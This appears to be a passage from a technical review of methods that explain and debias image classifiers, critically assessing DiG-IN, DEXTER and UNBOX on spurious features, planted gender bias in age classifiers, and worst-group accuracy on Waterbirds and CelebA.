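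The evaluation covers only eight neurons, and a high score is hard to judge without knowing how much of each image is background. If the object covers 20% of the picture, a heatmap spread evenly over the image would score 0.80, about what the spurious neurons scored. The labels are not fully independent of the measure, because the people who assigned them had also looked at heatmaps. Computing the same score on the unedited photographs would separate each neuron's normal behaviour from the effects of the edit.

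### Background that is enough by itself

A spurious feature is especially harmful if it can make a classifier predict an object that is absent. To test this, researchers can start with an image of something else, such as a boat, and add only the feature. In 2023, Neuhaus and colleagues identified several candidate features by looking at the images that activated them most. Augustin and colleagues then used DiG-IN to test two of them, one for "great white shark" and one for "fireboat".

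Both are directions in feature space. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in the last layer before the logits, $w$ the weights for the class and $\psi(x) = w \odot \phi(x)$ the list of each neuron's contribution to the logit. Principal component analysis finds the directions $v_l$ along which $\psi$ varies most among the training photographs of the class. Direction $l$ then contributes

$$\alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi(x) - \bar\psi,\; v_l\rangle$$

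to the logit, where $\bar\psi$ is the average over those photographs and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Added over all directions, these contributions equal the difference between the image's logit and the average for the class. An increase of 1 in $\alpha_l$ therefore means that this direction adds exactly 1 to the logit.

This makes it possible to calculate what the probability would have been if the edit had changed only the chosen direction in the classifier's last layer. The last column of the table gives this probability.

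| Starting image | Target class | Contribution before and after | Probability before and after | Expected from the direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireboat | Great white shark | −2.85, 3.38 | 2%, 29% | 91% |
| American alligator | Great white shark | −3.53, 1.01 | 9%, 41% | 90% |
| Pirate ship | Fireboat | −1.20, 2.63 | 22%, 99% | 93% |

In the first two images, changing the surface of the water was enough for the classifier to rank "great white shark" first. The probabilities of 29% and 41% are far below the calculated ones, so other changes must have lowered the shark's probability. In the pirate ship image, the other changes slightly raised the probability of "fireboat". The probability of "fireboat" also rose from 0% to 97% for a picture of a grey whale. The spurious feature of this class is a jet of water.

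These examples are good evidence that the features can be sufficient, but weaker evidence about how often the error would occur in practice, because Stable Diffusion drew the new water and the search adjusted it to raise the feature's activation. Photographs of boats on similar water would show whether the classifier makes the same mistake on real images.

### Age classifiers with a planted gender bias

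To test *DEXTER* on a planted bias, the researchers trained ResNet18 classifiers to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59 in FairFaces, a collection of face photographs. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in each age group. The other overrepresented men in the younger group and women in the older one. DEXTER then generated images for each class and had a language model write a report from the images' captions.

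| Age group | Training set | Verdict in the report | Gender | Other suspected biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | Too many men | Possibly biased | Slightly too many men | Skin tone, facial features |
| 20–29 | Balanced | Not biased | Diverse | None |
| 50–59 | Too many women | Biased | Mostly women | Youthful looks, lighter skin, serious expressions |
| 50–59 | Balanced | Not biased | No imbalance mentioned | Serious expressions |

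All four verdicts match the training data, and both reports on skewed classifiers identify the right gender. Guessing "biased" or "not biased" at random would get all four right about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but four reports are too few to estimate an error rate.

The reports also suggest biases that nobody planted. The one for the younger group lists skin tone and facial features before gender, which it mentions only cautiously. The classifier may have learned these other biases from the photographs, but they may equally come from the faces Stable Diffusion usually generates or from the captioning model, which had instructions to describe ethnic features. Someone who didn't already know that gender was the planted bias would have no good way to tell. Counting the men and women in the 50 images for each class, and comparing the counts between the two classifiers, would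 be a more direct test than interpreting the language model's prose.

The researchers also asked 100 people to rate the reports from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 4.0. However, they told participants in each question whether the classifier had a gender bias and in which direction, then asked whether the report identified it correctly. The ratings therefore measure whether people can find a known bias in the text, not whether they would have discovered it from the report alone. GPT-4 gave an average rating of 4.5, but its input also identified gender bias as the subject of the comparison.

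In another test, the same language model wrote reports from captions of real training images. A text model rated the similarity between these reports and DEXTER's at 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. All the reports follow the same template and discuss the same age groups, so a report on the wrong classifier might also score close to 0.9. Without the similarity between reports on the skewed and balanced classifiers, it is unclear how much of the score reflects the bias.

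### Using the words to retrain a classifier

Debiasing tests whether an explanation is useful in practice. Researchers use the words in the explanation to find neglected groups of training photographs, then train a new classifier that performs better on those groups. Two standard datasets with known biases are Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds shows land birds and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

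The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background (or gender) that the classifier handles worst. Suppose 95 of 100 water birds appear on water. A classifier that uses only the background gets those 95 right and the 5 on land wrong, so its accuracy is 95% on water birds overall but 0% on water birds on land. Ordinary training on Waterbirds gives an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%.

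DEXTER runs its prompt search four times for each class, each time excluding the words it has already found. It found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. CLIP then compares every training photograph with both lists. A land bird whose photograph matches the water words better goes into the group of land birds on water.

The new classifier trains with distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

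$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in g} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

Here $g$ is a group with $n_g$ photographs and $f_\theta$ is the classifier.

UNBOX, which needs only the classifier's probabilities, uses the same retraining procedure. Carnemolla and colleagues start its search with "a picture of a bird" or "a picture of a celebrity", so the auditor has to know what the classifier is for. A vision-language model describes each high-scoring image, and UNBOX takes its words from the most frequent descriptions. The words included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds.

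The next table compares the results with those of methods that look for biases in the training data. B2T extracts keywords from captions of misclassified photographs, and LADDER uses a language model to suggest biases based on uncertain predictions.

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 47.7% |
| LADDER | 92.4% | 89.2% |
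| B2T | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| DEXTER | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| UNBOX | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| True group labels | 89.9% | 90.0% |

DEXTER and UNBOX nearly match the methods that use training data and improve greatly on ordinary training, so the words they produce must be good enough to find most of the relevant photographs. But only the search for words works without data, since sorting the photographs and retraining the classifier require the training images and their class labels.

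The last row uses the correct group labels, yet DEXTER scores slightly higher on both datasets. DEXTER's groups can't be more accurate than the true labels, so differences of one or two percentage points near 90% probably come from retraining rather than from better explanations. The results with true labels also vary by about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

*DEXTER* also measures more directly how accurately the words sort the photographs. It reports F1 scores, which combine how many of the right photographs a method finds with how few wrong ones it includes. The words from four separate searches gave 0.99 for one class and 0.76 for the other, almost the same as B2T's 0.99 and 0.75. Using the five most frequent words from a single search instead lowered the scores to 0.98 and 0.66. The choice of words therefore matters, though the final accuracy depends on much else.

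Both biases are also easy to guess. Anyone who knows the task is to distinguish land birds from water birds might try "forest" and "lake" without examining the classifier. For CelebA, DEXTER's words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". Two identify the well-known gender bias, and the other two fit almost any photograph in the collection. The comparisons don't include words that a person or language model guessed from the task alone. If such words led to the same accuracy after retraining, the score would be little evidence of what the visualizations had contributed.

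The Waterbirds classifier has only two classes, land bird and water bird, so it must assign one of them even to a picture of an empty lake. A high "water bird" probability for the lake is therefore less surprising than a high "great white shark" probability for a boat, where the classifier has 999 other classes.

A planted bias that nobody would guess from the task, such as a faint colour tint on one class, would be a harder test, because the words would have to come from the classifier's responses and not from general knowledge about where birds live. It would also test a known weakness of UNBOX, whose search can fail when the relevant colour or texture is hard to put into words.
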